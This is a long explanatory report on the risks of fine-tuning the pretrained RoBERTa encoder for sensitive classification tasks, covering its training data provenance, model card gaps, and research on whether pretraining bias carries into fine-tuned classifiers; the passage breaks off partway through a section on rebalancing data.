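# Risks of Using Pretrained Open Language Models Such as RoBERTa in Sensitive Settings: Provenance, Fine-Tuning and Inherited Bias

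## What is a model such as RoBERTa, and how does it come to be used for sensitive decisions?

RoBERTa is a language model that researchers at Facebook (now Meta) released in July 2019. A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by training it on text. RoBERTa turns a passage into lists of numbers that capture much of its meaning, rather than holding a conversation as a chatbot does. A small piece of added software can use those numbers to sort the passage into categories such as urgent or routine, abusive or acceptable. Anyone can download the weights for free, train the model a little further on their own examples and run the result on an ordinary server. People have done this with patient notes, child protection files, online comments and student essays.

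An organisation that fine-tunes a downloaded model such as RoBERTa relies on a component that somebody else built. The model may have learned skewed associations with social groups from its original training text. The downloaded files may not come from their apparent source. Fine-tuning can also change more than the organisation intended. Following the model from its first training to its daily use helps show where these problems arise.

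### Pretraining by filling in blanks

Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, set out to replicate BERT, a model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google had introduced in *BERT*. They concluded that BERT had been trained too little, so they kept its design and trained it for longer, in bigger batches, on about ten times as much text. They also dropped BERT's second training task, predicting whether one passage followed another.

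What remained was masked language modelling, a fill-in-the-blank exercise that runs like this:

1. Software cuts the text into tokens (whole words or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of about 50,000) and packs them into passages of up to 512 tokens.
2. It picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with some other random token, and leaves the last 10% as they were. In a passage of 400 tokens, that makes about 60 picked tokens: 48 masked, 6 swapped for wrong ones and 6 untouched.
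3. For each of the 60 positions, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The cost is the negative logarithm of the probability on the original token, so a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6.
4. The software shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the cost, then takes the next batch.

RoBERTa went through 500,000 such rounds, with about 8,000 passages in each, on 1,024 graphics processors.

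The wrong and untouched tokens in step 2 look odd at first. Devlin and colleagues added them because the mask symbol never turns up in real use, and a model trained only on masked positions would meet a mismatch later. RoBERTa also gets a fresh random mask each time a passage comes round, whereas BERT's original code fixed its masks in advance. (That change made little difference in Liu and colleagues' own tests.)

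Nobody has to label the text, which is why the model can be trained on so much of it. The model gets better at filling blanks by picking up whatever regularities help, including grammar, facts, and which kinds of people writers tend to mention alongside which jobs, crimes or illnesses. The loss in step 3 is calculated the same way whether a regularity is useful or ugly.

### From download to live classifier

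Suppose a small team at a hospital wants software for its online patient forum that holds back abusive comments until a moderator has looked at them. Someone on the team downloads RoBERTa from Hugging Face, the main model hub (a website where developers publish models and others fetch them by name), where it is listed as FacebookAI/roberta-base. Despite the name, Hugging Face's own staff maintain the FacebookAI section of the site, according to Hugging Face's *Facebook AI community* page. The download contains a file of a little over 100 million weights and some small configuration files. The pretraining text shaped those weights, but it isn't included in the download.

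At this stage the model can fill blanks and do little else. Hugging Face's *RoBERTa base model* is a model card, a document that describes a model's data, uses and limits, and it says the model is "mostly intended to be fine-tuned". Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, and it needs labelled examples. The team might take 8,000 old comments, ask two moderators to mark each one abusive or acceptable, and set some aside for testing. These labels reflect the hospital's own judgement, including its blind spots. If the moderators tend to read one group's way of speaking as hostile, the classifier will learn to do the same from their labels.

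Next, the team's code attaches a classification head. RoBERTa puts a special token at the start of every passage, and its last layer produces 768 numbers at that position. Call this list $h$. The head multiplies $h$ by a table of new weights $W$, with one row for each label, and converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh)$$

With two labels, $W$ contains 1,536 weights. These are the only new weights in Devlin and colleagues' method, but Hugging Face's software adds another small layer for RoBERTa. The new weights are untrained at first, so the classifier's initial predictions are meaningless. The software prints a warning, which the user mayanksatnalika posted on the company's forum: "You should probably TRAIN this model on a down-stream task".

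The software then starts training. It runs a batch of 16 or 32 comments through the network, compares the probabilities with the moderators' labels, and adjusts all the weights, in both the head and the downloaded network underneath, to reduce the error. The adjustments are small. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned with a learning rate (the size of each step) of 0.00001 to 0.00003, which is 20 to 60 times smaller than the peak pretraining rate on the model card, and they made at most ten passes over the examples. Such light training is unlikely to erase most of what the network learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning also takes little computing power. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of their fine-tuning results in a few hours on a single graphics processor.

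The finished classifier gives each new comment a score, perhaps 0.62 for "abusive", and someone has to choose the decision threshold, the score at which a comment is held back. Leaving it at 0.5, as many teams do, is also a choice. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (Broyde and Joshi, 2026), a design for screening the messages of clinical software assistants, treats the threshold as a setting that each operator must calibrate to its own tolerance for missed violations. It also describes a version with two thresholds, in which the system passes anything below the lower one, blocks anything above the upper one and sends the uncertain cases in between to a second, larger model. The forum team could send those cases to a human instead.

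The pretraining text, the weight files, the labelled comments and the threshold all shape the classifier before it goes live, but the hospital controls only the last two.

Researchers have built systems similar to this imaginary one. *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification*, a systematic review, describes how Savage and colleagues fine-tuned a biomedical variant of RoBERTa on hospital notes that two physicians had labelled for active bleeding. The aim was to identify patients who should trigger an alert about preventing blood clots. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients' Message Classifications* reports on fine-tuning two medical versions of BERT, alongside OpenAI's GPT-4o, to sort outpatients' messages by urgency inside a secure hospital cloud.

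### Encoders and generative models

RoBERTa is an encoder model. It interprets each word using the words on both sides, which suits tasks that assign a label to a complete text. A generative model, such as those in the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, uses only the preceding words and produces text one token at a time. According to Hugging Face's *Transformer Architectures*, developers usually pretrain modern generative models to predict the next token, then fine-tune them to follow requests, a step called instruction tuning. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights, whether or not the training data is public.

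The forum team could use a generative model without training it, by prompting it to judge whether a comment is abusive, or it could fine-tune one. Because generative models are large, people often fine-tune them with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Aljohani (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with seven billion weights on children's emergency records, and the resulting model assigned urgency scores more accurately than GPT-4o and other proprietary models. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuned open models from several families matched or beat strong commercial models that had received no examples. LoRA did well across most of these families, and full fine-tuning worked best for some of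 the smaller models.

An organisation has different things to check with each design. An encoder classifier can only return one of its labels, with a probability that the operator can compare with a threshold. A generative model can return anything, including a fluent but wrong explanation, and its behaviour also depends on the wording of the prompt and on instruction-tuning data that somebody else chose. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, adds that commercial services for generative models often return just a label, or a confidence figure that users cannot compare across versions. This limit comes from the service, so a hospital that runs an open-weight generative model on its own machines can still read the token probabilities directly.

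### Scale of use, and why small models persist

In mid-June 2026, the RoBERTa page showed 10,015,773 downloads over the previous month and listed 2,344 fine-tuned versions and 322 adapters (small sets of add-on weights, such as those LoRA produces). A larger version, roberta-large, had 13.4 million monthly downloads at the start of June.

These figures need some care. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed five years of Hugging Face's download logs and found that automated software inflates the raw counts for models from before 2023 by repeatedly loading them without any real use. They prefer to count a download only if the model is less than a year old, which would exclude every recent download of RoBERTa. The number of downloads for real use must lie somewhere between ten million and none, and we cannot tell where from the public data. The count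 of fine-tuned versions is also incomplete. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open models, traces these versions through a tag on each model's page that names its parent. A classifier that a hospital trains and keeps on its own server has no page or tag, so the most sensitive uses are probably the most likely to be missing.

There are still good reasons to choose a small model. Valdes Gonzalez compared fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a compressed BERT) with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard text classification tasks. Classifying a million film reviews cost about $33 with RoBERTa, compared with $843 for GPT-4o and $1,175 for Claude when neither was given examples. Claude scored slightly higher than RoBERTa on the reviews, 96.5 to 94.8 on a 100-point measure that balances misses and false alarms. RoBERTa scored higher on news topics, 94.6 to 91.4. Both generative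 models are now old, so the accuracy comparison is dated.

The speed results are more mixed than Valdes Gonzalez's summary, which says encoders have response times 10 to 100 times lower. RoBERTa, running on two processor cores, took a median of 622 milliseconds per film review, while GPT-4o took 345. On shorter news items, RoBERTa was about twice as fast as GPT-4o. Broyde and Joshi found a wider gap with a different encoder, which has 335 million weights. It took 39 milliseconds per check on a laptop, compared with 569 for a call to a cloud model, with almost equal accuracy (98.9% and 99.2%). Much of the time saved comes from not sending requests over the internet.

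Running a model locally also keeps records in the building, which may matter more than money to a hospital or a child protection agency. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) used a small local generative model to produce 2,799 usable labelled patient messages, then trained three DistilBERT classifiers on them, so no real data left the institution. The classifiers clearly outperformed the generative model when it was prompted to do the same task. The test messages were also synthetic, so this is weak evidence of how the classifiers would perform on messages from real patients. Small encoders have also done well on real messages, at least in in-house tests. In September 2026, Ma, Achiche and colleagues reported in *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers* that plain BERT scored best on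 one such test, which used messages about HIV treatment.

### Sensitive settings and two kinds of harm

A sensitive setting is one where a model's output can affect a person's health, safety, liberty, schooling, income or standing, or where the text itself is confidential. The EU's AI Act has a narrower category of high-risk systems, which serve listed purposes in eight areas. These areas include education, employment, essential services and law enforcement, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Act's recitals, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, add emergency patient triage because such systems decide matters of life and health. Comment moderation has no entry of its own on the list, although a patient could be harmed if their plea for help sits unseen in a queue.

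Harm in these settings takes two forms, which writers on bias often conflate. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out. Allocational harm affects what people receive, such as credit, a job or a place in the queue. The fill-in-the-blank exercise gives an example of representational harm. In *Bias and limitations*, a page from Hugging Face's online course, BERT completes "This man works as a ..." with lawyer, carpenter, doctor, waiter and mechanic. Its top five completions for "This woman works as a ..." are nurse, waitress, teacher, maid and prostitute.

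That list has not itself deprived anyone of a job or a hospital bed, which would be an allocational harm. Whether the same associations change a fine-tuned classifier's decisions about people has to be measured separately. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that many skipped this step. About a fifth of the papers gave allocational harm as a motivation, yet only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues also argue that biased depictions of people do damage in their own right, and that researchers should stop treating them as a stand-in for other harms.

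Differences in performance between groups are hard to place in this scheme. Blodgett and colleagues count them as representational harm, while *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) puts them in a separate category, "capability fairness". For a classifier in use, the consequence matters more than the category. If the forum software holds back one group's harmless comments more often than others', members of that group get less of what the forum provides.

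### Measuring unequal errors

Two rates describe a classifier's mistakes. The true positive rate is the share of real cases it catches. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases it wrongly flags:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{real cases flagged}}{\text{all real cases}} \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{non-cases flagged}}{\text{all non-cases}}$$

Take two groups of patients on the forum. Each group posts 1,000 harmless comments and 100 abusive ones.

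| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 40 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 4% | 8% |
| Abusive comments | 100 | 100 |
| Abusive comments flagged | 80 | 80 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |

The classifier labels 2,040 of the 2,200 comments correctly, an accuracy of 93%, and a team that looked only at this figure would not notice a problem. It catches abuse equally well in both groups. But it is twice as likely to flag a harmless comment from group B as one from group A, and half of the comments it flags from group B are harmless, compared with a third for group A.

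Raising the threshold would flag fewer harmless comments in both groups, but it would also let more abuse through and would not necessarily close the gap between the groups. Which error rate matters more depends on how the system is used. On a forum, a false positive silences someone. In a system that looks for urgent messages from patients, the worse mistake is usually missing a real emergency, so the first thing to check is whether the true positive rate differs between groups.

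## What was RoBERTa trained on, and can anyone outside check?

Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on five collections of English text totaling just over 160 GB. They described each collection in a sentence or two and released the model and the code, but not the text. Only one of the five, OpenWebText, is still public in what appears to be its original form. Outsiders have to rely on leftover copies and reconstructions to check the other four, which make up three quarters of the text.

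### The five collections

| Collection | Size | Share | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-News | 76 GB | 47% | English news articles crawled between September 2016 and February 2019 (63 million of them) |
| OpenWebText | 38 GB | 24% | Web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes |
| Stories | 31 GB | 19% | Web pages whose wording most resembled the questions in a reasoning test |
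| English Wikipedia | 12 GB | 7% | Articles, without lists, tables and headers |
| BookCorpus | 4 GB | 2% | Free self-published books of at least 20,000 words, all from one website |

Liu and colleagues gave a combined figure of 16 GB for Wikipedia and BookCorpus. The split comes from *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021), which describes later models trained on the same five collections plus a sixth.

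The CC-News articles come from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies large parts of the web and lets anyone download the results. *INFINI-NEWS Corpus* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) reports that Common Crawl's news crawler works from a chosen list of news sites and adds pages found in the main crawls. RoBERTa's articles start one month after the news archive does. Common Crawl described the archive's first release as "at an early stage in its development" and promised better coverage later. So nearly half of RoBERTa's training text came from whichever outlets the crawler had reached in its first two and a half years. When patients, defendants and families in care appear in the news, it is usually because a journalist is writing about them.

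Reddit users chose the pages in OpenWebText but mostly didn't write them. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) points out that Reddit's users skew male, so selecting pages by their popularity there gives men more say over what goes into the training text.

In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, Trinh and Le (2018) built Stories as training text for the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test in which a program must work out who or what a pronoun refers to. They scored Common Crawl documents by how many word sequences each shared with the test questions, then kept the top 0.1%, nearly a million documents. The best match scored only 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the resemblance was loose. The selected documents were mostly long narratives with several characters and many pronouns.

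None of the five collections consists of clinical notes, case files or school essays, and the text is old. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 generative models on different selections of text and found that models did worse on material written before or after their pretraining text, even after substantial fine-tuning. They didn't test encoders like RoBERTa, and the effect was stronger in larger models, so it may be mild in one this small. But RoBERTa was released before COVID-19 was named, so a hospital that fine-tunes it in 2026 has only its own examples to teach the model what the word means.

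### What is in OpenWebText

Gehman and colleagues ran all of OpenWebText, about eight million documents, through Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic (roughly, rude enough to drive people out of a discussion). They counted a document as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more. By that measure, 2.1% of OpenWebText, or around 170,000 documents, was toxic. The rate was 4.3% for WebText, the private collection that OpenWebText imitates and that OpenAI used for GPT-2, even though OpenAI had blocked a list of offensive Reddit communities.

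Three of the researchers read 100 of the documents and agreed with the classifier 88% of the time. But the classifier tends to overrate toxicity in text that mentions minorities or is in African American English, and it can miss hostility that avoids swear words, so the true share could be above or below 2.1%. The score is also a poor measure of stereotyping, since a polite article in which every nurse is a woman would get a low toxicity score.

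Gehman and colleagues then traced where the links had been shared. At least 212,000 documents, about 3%, had been linked in Reddit communities that the site later banned or quarantined (put behind a warning, with restricted access). At least 40,000 came from The_Donald, a quarantined community, and 4,000 from WhiteRights, a banned one. On average, these pages were considerably more toxic than pages from other communities, though people in such communities also link to ordinary newspapers, so a link from there doesn't make a page hateful.

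The audit's figure for unreliable news is harder to use. Gehman and colleagues report that at least 272,000 documents, or 12%, came from news sites that other researchers had rated as low or mixed in reliability. They counted only documents that appear in both OpenWebText and WebText, and the paper describes the 12% as a share of those with a rating. But 272,000 is also 12% of all 2.3 million documents in the overlap, so either nearly every document had a rating or the paper's description is slightly inaccurate. In both cases, it would be wrong to say that 12% of OpenWebText is unreliable news.

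RoBERTa's developers appear not to have filtered out toxic pages before training. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues list simple quality rules for RoBERTa's data but no toxicity filter. In their own experiments, models trained on text filtered for toxicity produced less toxic language but generalised less well. Gehman and colleagues add that filtering with Perspective API could remove a disproportionate amount of writing by African American authors, and a model trained on the remaining text might then do worse on text from people who aren't white.

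### What is in BookCorpus

BookCorpus is a small part of RoBERTa's data, but researchers have examined it more closely than the rest. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) examined the files that its creators at the University of Toronto and MIT had once distributed. The creators had reported 11,038 books, but Bandy and Vincent found 7,185 different ones, of which 2,930 appeared more than once and six appeared five times. They also found 98 empty files.

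All the books came from Smashwords, a site where authors publish their own e-books. Romance made up 26% of the collection, compared with 16% of everything listed on Smashwords in 2021, and 600 entries were in a folder for vampire books. One romance is tagged "alpha male" and "submissive female" on the site. Bandy and Vincent cite it as an example of text that could teach a model gender stereotypes, but they didn't measure how common such books are. They also searched for words on a standard list of obscenities and found them in 984,028 of the 74 million sentences, about 1.3%. Many of those sentences were harmless, including 250 instances of "oh, shit."

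Gehman and colleagues offer indirect evidence on the same point. They had five generative models continue the openings of non-toxic sentences, 25 times per opening. GPT-1, trained on a corpus of books, produced at least one toxic continuation for 60% of the openings, compared with 48% for GPT-2, trained on web pages. Gehman and colleagues suggest that the books caused the higher rate, since the books themselves scored high for toxicity. Any such effect would be weaker in RoBERTa, because books made up only about a fortieth of its training text.

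The writers whose books are in BookCorpus had not agreed to this use of their work. Bandy and Vincent found 111 copies of a notice forbidding redistribution "for commercial or non-commercial purposes", along with hundreds of similar notices, and concluded that distributing BookCorpus had broken the copyright terms of many books. They left the exact nature of the violations to copyright experts. Their findings may not match RoBERTa's copy exactly, because they couldn't establish which version of the files other researchers had used.

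### Rebuilding the training text

Du, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *GLM*, tried to train a model on the same data as RoBERTa for a fair comparison, but Stories was no longer publicly available, and neither was RoBERTa's version of CC-News. They left out Stories, used another team's set of English news articles and replaced OpenWebText with a larger successor. Their 158 GB dataset was close to RoBERTa's in size but differed in content. In the same year, *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* listed all five original collections among its training data, so at least one team still had copies.

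Stories may since have resurfaced. A third party has uploaded a dataset to Hugging Face under the name *STORIES*, labelled as the original. It has 947,247 documents and takes up 34.2 billion bytes (31.8 GB, at 1,024³ bytes per GB). Both numbers fit the published descriptions, but the uploader doesn't explain where the files came from, and a match in size is fairly weak evidence. Another Hugging Face dataset, *cc-stories*, is certainly not the original. Its maker explains that the original had disappeared from its source, so they followed Trinh and Le's recipe again. The resulting file is 855 MB, less than 3% of the size of the collection that RoBERTa's developers used.

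For CC-News, Du and colleagues' account still seems to hold. The raw crawl is public, and Lazzaroni and colleagues have extracted 1.36 billion articles from it, up to April 2026. Their yearly counts imply somewhat over 70 million English articles for the period RoBERTa's data covers, if English's share was 38% then, as it is overall. Liu and colleagues had 63 million, so a rebuild could come reasonably close, but it couldn't be exact because they don't say how they filtered the articles.

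The choice of filter can matter a lot. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) used 150 million English articles from a longer period of the same crawl, totaling 385 GB. That is about 2.6 KB per article, more than twice the 1.2 KB in RoBERTa's set. Anyone who searches Hugging Face for the dataset may instead find the one described in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CC-News*, which has 708,241 articles, about 1% of what RoBERTa's developers collected.

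The two oldest collections, BookCorpus and Wikipedia, are also hard to check. BookCorpus no longer has an official public version, and its web page directs visitors to collect their own from Smashwords. Bandy and Vincent got the old files through a security hole in the site, which they reported. *On the comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) had criticized BookCorpus's unavailability a year earlier. Wikipedia is easy to download, but Liu and colleagues don't give a snapshot date when they describe their data. They also mention another team that started from the same Wikipedia and BookCorpus text and had 13 GB after cleaning instead of 16 GB.

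RoBERTa's data seems less public than Longpre, Yauney and colleagues' rating suggests. They rate it as partly public, meaning that all the component collections are public and only the final mixture isn't. A hospital that wants to know whether RoBERTa's training text included a leaked patient record, or the comments in a public test set, can search OpenWebText and the various rebuilds. It might find a match, but it can't rule the text out if it finds nothing.

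### The model card

Staff at Hugging Face wrote RoBERTa's model card because the original team did not write one, according to the disclaimer at the top. The card appears under the FacebookAI name, so a hurried reader could easily mistake it for Meta's own description.

The card lists the five collections and gives their total size. It warns that the training data contains a lot of unfiltered internet content that is "far from neutral", and illustrates this with the model's top completions for two sentences:

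| "The man worked as a ..." | Probability | "The Black woman worked as a ..." | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| mechanic | 8.7% | waitress | 22.2% |
| waiter | 8.2% | prostitute | 19.3% |
| butcher | 7.3% | maid | 6.5% |
| miner | 4.6% | secretary | 5.4% |
| guard | 4.0% | nurse | 5.2% |

The right-hand list is ugly and also narrower. Its five jobs take up 59% of the probability, compared with 33% for the man's. But the test is poorly designed. The second sentence changes both gender and race, and the card has no results for "the woman", "the Black man" or "the white woman", so it doesn't show how much each change contributes. A single wording is also a small sample. The card then states, without evidence, that the bias will affect every fine-tuned version.

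The card also lacks error rates for different groups of people, guidance on high-stakes uses and any findings from the OpenWebText or BookCorpus audits, all of which a team choosing a model for sensitive work would want to know. It still describes BookCorpus as "11,038 unpublished books", although the books' authors had published them on Smashwords, and Bandy and Vincent showed in 2021 that over a third were duplicates.

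The machine-readable dataset tags on Hugging Face's *roberta-base* page list only BookCorpus and Wikipedia, so an automated inventory that relied on them would miss about 90% of the training text. Looking the model up in Microsoft's catalogue doesn't help, because its entry repeats Hugging Face's description almost word for word.

### Disclosure has declined since

Despite these gaps, RoBERTa's developers disclosed more than many do now. In their study of Hugging Face downloads, Longpre and colleagues used trained annotators to look up the training data of 2,875 heavily downloaded models, including image and speech models. The table gives the share of downloads that went to models in two of the study's categories.

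| | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Training data not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

These are shares of downloads, so they could fall because users moved from older encoders to newer generative models, even if no developer had become more secretive. For an organisation picking a popular model in 2025, the effect is the same either way. "Disclosed and available" is also a fairly loose standard, because collections can disappear after a developer has named them, as happened with RoBERTa.

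Hugging Face's records also often omit which earlier model a developer started from, which is partly why Longpre and colleagues needed annotators. A team that downloads a fine-tuned classifier may therefore not know which pretraining text to ask about.

Some developers publish their training text and code as well as their weights. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI does this for its OLMo models, so an outsider can search for a phrase in the same text the developers used. OLMo models are generative, so a team that wants a small encoder can't simply substitute one for RoBERTa. Open data can also go unexamined for years. BookCorpus's creators introduced it in 2015 and distributed it openly for a time, but Bandy and Vincent's audit didn't appear until 2021, by which time developers had used the dataset to train more than thirty well-known language models.

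## Does bias in the pretrained model carry over into a classifier built on it?

In RoBERTa's model card, staff at Hugging Face wrote that the model's bias "will also affect all fine-tuned versions". If so, the hospital team with the patient forum could not remove that bias by fine-tuning, and its best defence would be to pick another model. Otherwise, the team would do better to work on its own 8,000 labelled comments.

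In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) use the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the claim that stereotypes and other skewed associations in a pretrained model persist through fine-tuning and cause harm in the finished system's task. A weaker version holds that the pretrained model mostly determines the harm. The skewed associations in the pretrained model are called upstream bias, and the finished classifier's unequal errors are called downstream bias. Steed and colleagues tested the hypothesis on RoBERTa. Their results mostly counted against it, but one result, on comment moderation, supports it.

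### How Steed and colleagues measured bias

Researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks, one of which was to classify online biographies into 28 occupations. They removed the pronouns from the more than 400,000 biographies in the data, so the classifier could detect gender only from indirect signs such as the word "mother". If a recruiter used a classifier like this to search for surgeons, they might never contact a surgeon whose biography it misclassified.

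The downstream measure for an occupation $y$ compares the true positive rates for people who use each set of pronouns:

$$\text{TPB}_y = \frac{\text{TPR}_{y,\text{she/her}}}{\text{TPR}_{y,\text{he/him}}}$$

If the classifier recognises 78% of the surgeons who use he/him and 60% of those who use she/her, the ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.77, and the inverse is 1.3.

The upstream measure uses RoBERTa's fill-in-the-blank ability before any fine-tuning. Take a sentence such as "___ is a surgeon". Let $p$ be the probability of a pronoun in the blank, and $\pi$ its probability when the occupation is masked too. Then

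$$\text{PRB}_y = \log\frac{p_{y,\text{she}}}{\pi_{y,\text{she}}} - \log\frac{p_{y,\text{he}}}{\pi_{y,\text{he}}}$$

A score of zero means the occupation doesn't tilt the model towards either pronoun. If the word "surgeon" halved the probability of "she" and raised the probability of "he" by a fifth, the score would be about −0.88.

In the comment task, the classifier labels comments as toxic or not. The dataset contains just under 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and Steed and colleagues looked at 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim". The downstream measure for a term is the false positive rate among comments that mention it, divided by the overall false positive rate. A value of 2 for "Muslim" means that harmless comments containing the word are flagged twice as often as harmless comments in general. The formula printed in the paper conditions on toxic comments,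 which would measure missed abuse, but this contradicts the surrounding text and looks like a misprint. To measure upstream bias, they had RoBERTa complete phrases such as "gay people are ...", took the 20 most likely words and used a sentiment classifier to score how negative those words were.

### Removing or altering the pretraining

If downstream bias comes from the pretrained model, then changing the pretrained model should change it. Steed and colleagues tried three kinds of change before fine-tuning:

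- They started from random weights, with no pretraining at all, and averaged over ten runs.
- They added random noise to the embedding table, which converts each token into its first list of numbers. One version drew the noise from a uniform distribution and another from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) one.
- They applied a published debiasing method, SentDebias. It estimates a few directions $v_j$ that capture gender in the embeddings, then subtracts the part of each embedding $h$ that lies along them: $\hat h = h - \gamma\sum_j \langle h, v_j\rangle v_j$.

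With $\gamma = 1$, SentDebias removes the gender component. Steed and colleagues went as high as $\gamma = 50$, which by the formula flips the component's sign and makes it 49 times as large. This is a good test because the change is so large.

The table shows the correlation between the pattern of bias after each change and the pattern for ordinary RoBERTa, across occupations or identity terms. A correlation of 1 means the patterns are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

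| Change before fine-tuning | Biographies, upstream | Biographies, downstream | Comments, upstream | Comments, downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| SentDebias, $\gamma = 50$ | 0.87 | 0.96 | | |

The top row shows that without pretraining, the upstream pattern disappears, but the finished biography classifier still favours the same pronouns in the same occupations. However much debiasing Steed and colleagues applied, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon who used he/him as one who used she/her.

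There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. A correlation compares patterns and ignores size, so it would stay at 1 if every gap shrank by half. Steed and colleagues also found that the gaps for biographies barely moved, but the typical bias for comments fell modestly when they added noise or skipped pretraining. The largest biases, including the one against "gay", did not fall and may have grown.

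The other problem is that accuracy fell without pretraining, from 86.3% to 80.4% on biographies and from 94.3% to 67.4% on comments. A comment filter that is wrong a third of the time is too inaccurate to deploy, and some of its errors probably have little to do with prejudice. The 0.64 is therefore much harder to interpret than the 0.93.

### Bias in the fine-tuning examples

Upstream and downstream bias do go together in ordinary RoBERTa. Their correlation is 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms, which at first sight looks like transfer. Steed and colleagues suggest another explanation: people from the same culture wrote the pretraining text and the fine-tuning text, so the same stereotypes turn up in both. They tried to separate the two sources with a regression:

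$$\log \text{TPB}_{m,y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{PRB}_{m,y,s} + \beta_2\, d_y + f_s + c_m$$

Here $d_y$ is the share of she/her biographies for occupation $y$ in the fine-tuning data, and $f_s$ and $c_m$ absorb differences between sentence templates $s$ and model versions $m$. If the hypothesis held in its strong form, $\beta_1$ would be large and $\beta_2$ small. They found the reverse:

| | Change in the predictor | Change in the downstream measure |
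|---|---|---|
| Biographies, upstream bias | 0.3 lower | 0.5% higher |
| Biographies, fine-tuning data | 10 points more she/her | 6.5% higher |
| Comments, upstream bias | 0.1 more negative | 3.7% higher |
| Comments, fine-tuning data | 10 points more toxic mentions | 6.3% higher |

Debiasing changed the result for nurses by 0.3, so the top row shows almost no effect. Steed and colleagues also repeated the fill-in-the-blank test after fine-tuning and found that even the model's pronoun preferences now followed the fine-tuning data rather than its original ones.

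The case is weaker for comments than the paper's summary suggests. According to that summary, bias in the fine-tuning data explains most of the variation in downstream bias. That is about right for biographies, because the upstream score alone accounts for 3% of the variation and adding the she/her share brings it to 50%. For comments, the two figures are 7% and 29%, so the regression leaves most of the variation unexplained. The 3.7% in the table also averages over versions of RoBERTa with added noise or scrubbed training data. For unmodified RoBERTa, which is what a hospital would download, the coefficients are nearly equal, at 0.59 for upstream bias and 0.65 for toxic mentions.

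Fine-tuning data can also be biased in a way that no count of words will reveal, because people supply the labels. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two widely used sets of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for abuse. Tweets whose wording suggested African American English were much likelier to carry the label "offensive" in one set (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35). Sap and colleagues then trained classifiers on each set:

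| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Non-offensive tweets wrongly called offensive (first set) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Non-abusive tweets wrongly called abusive (second set) | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Overall accuracy (first set) | 94.3% | 87.5% |

In the first set, the classifier flagged harmless tweets in African American English five times as often, even though it was more accurate on that dialect overall. A team that compared only accuracy would have concluded that the bias was in the opposite direction. The false positive rates may also be too low, because they were calculated by treating the crowdworkers' labels as correct. If a worker wrongly labeled a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier agreed, the classifier's error was counted as a correct prediction.

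To test whether the labels could change, Sap and colleagues had new workers rate 1,351 tweets. Without extra information, workers judged that an African American English tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings. The figure fell to 33.1% when they saw the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were the same, so the difference must lie in how people read them. Three quarters of the workers were white, though, and a desire not to seem prejudiced may explain some of the drop.

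These classifiers started from GloVe, an older and much simpler set of word vectors, rather than from RoBERTa or any other pretrained language model. Sap and colleagues say that the choice of classifier made no difference in early trials. The forum team could therefore start from an ideal pretrained model and still get a dialect bias from its two moderators' labels.

### The limits of rebalancing and scrubbing

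Because the fine-tuning data matter so much, Steed and colleagues tried the two simplest ways to fix them. They rebalanced the biographies by dropping some until each occupation had equal numbers using he/him and she/her. They scrubbed the comments by deleting those that mentioned an identity term, either only the toxic ones or all of them.

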